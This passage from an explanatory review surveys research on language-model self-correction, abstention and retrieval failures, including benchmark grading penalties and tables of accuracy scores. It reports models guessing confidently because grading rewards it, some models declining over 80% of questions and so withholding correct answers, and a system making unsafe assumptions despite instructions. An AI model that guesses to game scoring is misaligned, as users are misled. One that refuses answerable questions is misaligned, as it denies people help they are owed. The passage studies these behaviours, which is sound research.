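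Kamoi and colleagues' objection to unequal access applies here, because ChatGPT could search only while revising. ReAct is a fairer baseline because it could search from the start. It scored 52.0% on AmbigNQ, 63.7% on TriviaQA and 39.1% on HotpotQA, lower than CRITIC on all three. CRITIC led by only 1.2 points on HotpotQA, or six questions.

### Why models guess

When a model lacks a fact and has no outside source to consult, the useful result of rechecking its answer is to withdraw the guess. Models often don't do this, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this is partly because of how they are usually graded.

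Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so declining can never score more than guessing. A random guess at a birthday, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for declining. The other, WildBench, gave partial credit.

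They propose stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point, and a random birthday loses 0.995 points on average. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

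Applying these penalties to Qwen's answers on SimpleQA reverses some of the rankings. Neither paper makes this calculation.

| Qwen3.5-9B on 300 questions | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 15 | −248 | −2,352 |
| Told to request missing facts | 6 | −39 | −399 |
| Requests answered with passages | 180 | 126 | −306 |
| Passages with every question | 216 | 182 | −90 |
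| "I don't know" to every question | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The instruction to request missing facts lowered Qwen's accuracy when nobody answered the requests. With the instruction, however, Qwen scores better overall if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 points. At a penalty of one point, Qwen would have scored higher still by declining every question. Qwen was not told of any penalty, and it might have declined more often if it had been. This is why Kalai and colleagues want the confidence target stated in the instructions.

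Kalai and colleagues point out that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when a search fails to settle a question, ordinary grading still rewards guessing over admitting that the search failed.

They support their case about grading with an argument about incentives, and did not train a model with the new scoring. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a related approach, in which developers trained a model to answer factual questions only when it knew the answer and to abstain otherwise. This training made up about 3% of the model's reinforcement learning. Confident errors fell as training progressed, while accuracy on questions the model knew stayed roughly stable. The report also warns that too much abstention makes a model safe but unhelpful.

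### Knowing when to decline

Abstention is useful only if a model declines the questions it would get wrong. Qwen could do this to a limited extent. After the cautious instruction, it still gave 40% of its right answers (6 of 15) and 17% of its wrong ones (45 of 263), assuming these answers came from the same questions as before. But 45 of the 51 answers it still gave were wrong.

Other models can be too cautious. When Zhao and colleagues told GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to answer only when sure, both declined more than 80% of questions, so the researchers dropped the instruction for those two models. Without it, each answered more than 20% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so the instruction had almost certainly prevented some correct answers.

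Leaving out the instruction can cause the opposite problem. In another test without it, Qwen3-8B gave wrong answers to over 90% of SimpleQA questions, and o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to over 70%. How often a model declines evidently depends heavily on the wording of the prompt, and is a poor measure of what the model has stored.

A model's stated confidence can also be hard to interpret. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) instructed 14 models to report a confidence of zero whenever they had not given a factual answer. Compliance ranged across models from 6.9% to 79.6% of abstentions, with a median of 35.6%. When they did not comply, eleven models mostly reported 1, and Claude 5 Sonnet tended to give values such as 0.95.

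Those high numbers may reflect the models' confidence in their decision to abstain. They measure how well the models follow the instruction rather than how well they know their limits. They still matter for self-correction, because a program that used stated confidence to decide when to search could mistake a model's "I don't know" for a near-certain answer and skip the search.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) tests a more radical approach, in which training discourages models from recalling facts at all and makes them rely on supplied evidence. The researchers then trained the models further on examples that replaced their wrong answers with "I don't know the answer". These models scored an average F1 of 29.0 on LAMA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 23.2 for the baseline models. The improvement is modest, and models trained this way depend even more on the quality of the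 evidence they receive.

### When supplied information fails

Even with passages for every question, Qwen gave 34 wrong answers and left 50 questions unanswered. Missing source text can explain at most seven of these 84 cases. In the rest, the three passages may not have contained the answer, or Qwen may have used it incorrectly or not at all. Jin and colleagues do not report how often each occurred.

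Their HotpotQA results show how much the scores depend on finding the right passage. They asked the same 300 questions twice, first with the relevant paragraphs in the prompt among some irrelevant ones, and then with a Wikipedia search tool instead. These are the scores with the interface harness and no skill.

| Model | Paragraphs supplied | Model has to search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.3% | 25.9% |
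| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.2% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 62.0% | 22.6% |

All three models lost more than half of their right answers when they had to find the paragraphs themselves. The scoring requires an exact match, so answer format could explain some of these failures. Still, the gap suggests that the 72% on SimpleQA would be considerably lower with an ordinary search.

Search can also make a model's answers worse. In Gou and colleagues' trial, ReAct scored 63.7% on TriviaQA, while ChatGPT scored 72.9% by reasoning step by step from its own knowledge. ChatGPT evidently had many TriviaQA facts in its weights already, and an unhelpful search result can distract a model from an answer it would otherwise have given.

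A model may find the right answer but fail to give it in the answer field. On HotpotQA with the paragraphs supplied, GPT-5.6-sol's score fell from 62.0% to 13.6% when it used a skill that Qwen had written for itself. The skill led GPT-5.6-sol to fill the answer field with a worksheet of extracted facts. A right answer still appeared somewhere in 74.1% of its responses, compared with 76.8% without the skill. Reflection did not raise the score, which was 12.2% afterward.

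False passages are a harder problem, and none of these experiments deliberately included any. If a page gives the wrong birthday for someone whose birthday the model never stored, the model cannot detect the error from its own knowledge, and checking its answer against the page would only confirm the error. Comparing several pages helps only if they did not copy the date from one another.

Checking an answer against its sources can also go wrong when the sources are sound. In *Self-Reflective Chain-of-Thought (SRCoT)*, Broszio, Hoffmann and Paschke (2026) built a system that retrieves local documents, drafts a report, lists what is missing and searches again before revising. An optional step splits the draft into separate claims and looks for evidence for each one. If a draft recommended a drug for nausea, this step would look up the local rules on when to avoid the drug and note that the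 patient's age and allergies are unknown. The system can then revise, search further, ask a person or abstain.

Broszio and colleagues tested the system on invented cases from emergency medicine and emergency operations. It often marked gaps openly, but it also attributed statements to the wrong source, left claims without evidence and made unsafe assumptions despite instructions not to. The researchers did not compare it with a simpler system, so these cases cannot show whether the extra steps reduce errors. They treat the evidence check as a diagnostic aid rather than a test of truth, and say a person must review the output.
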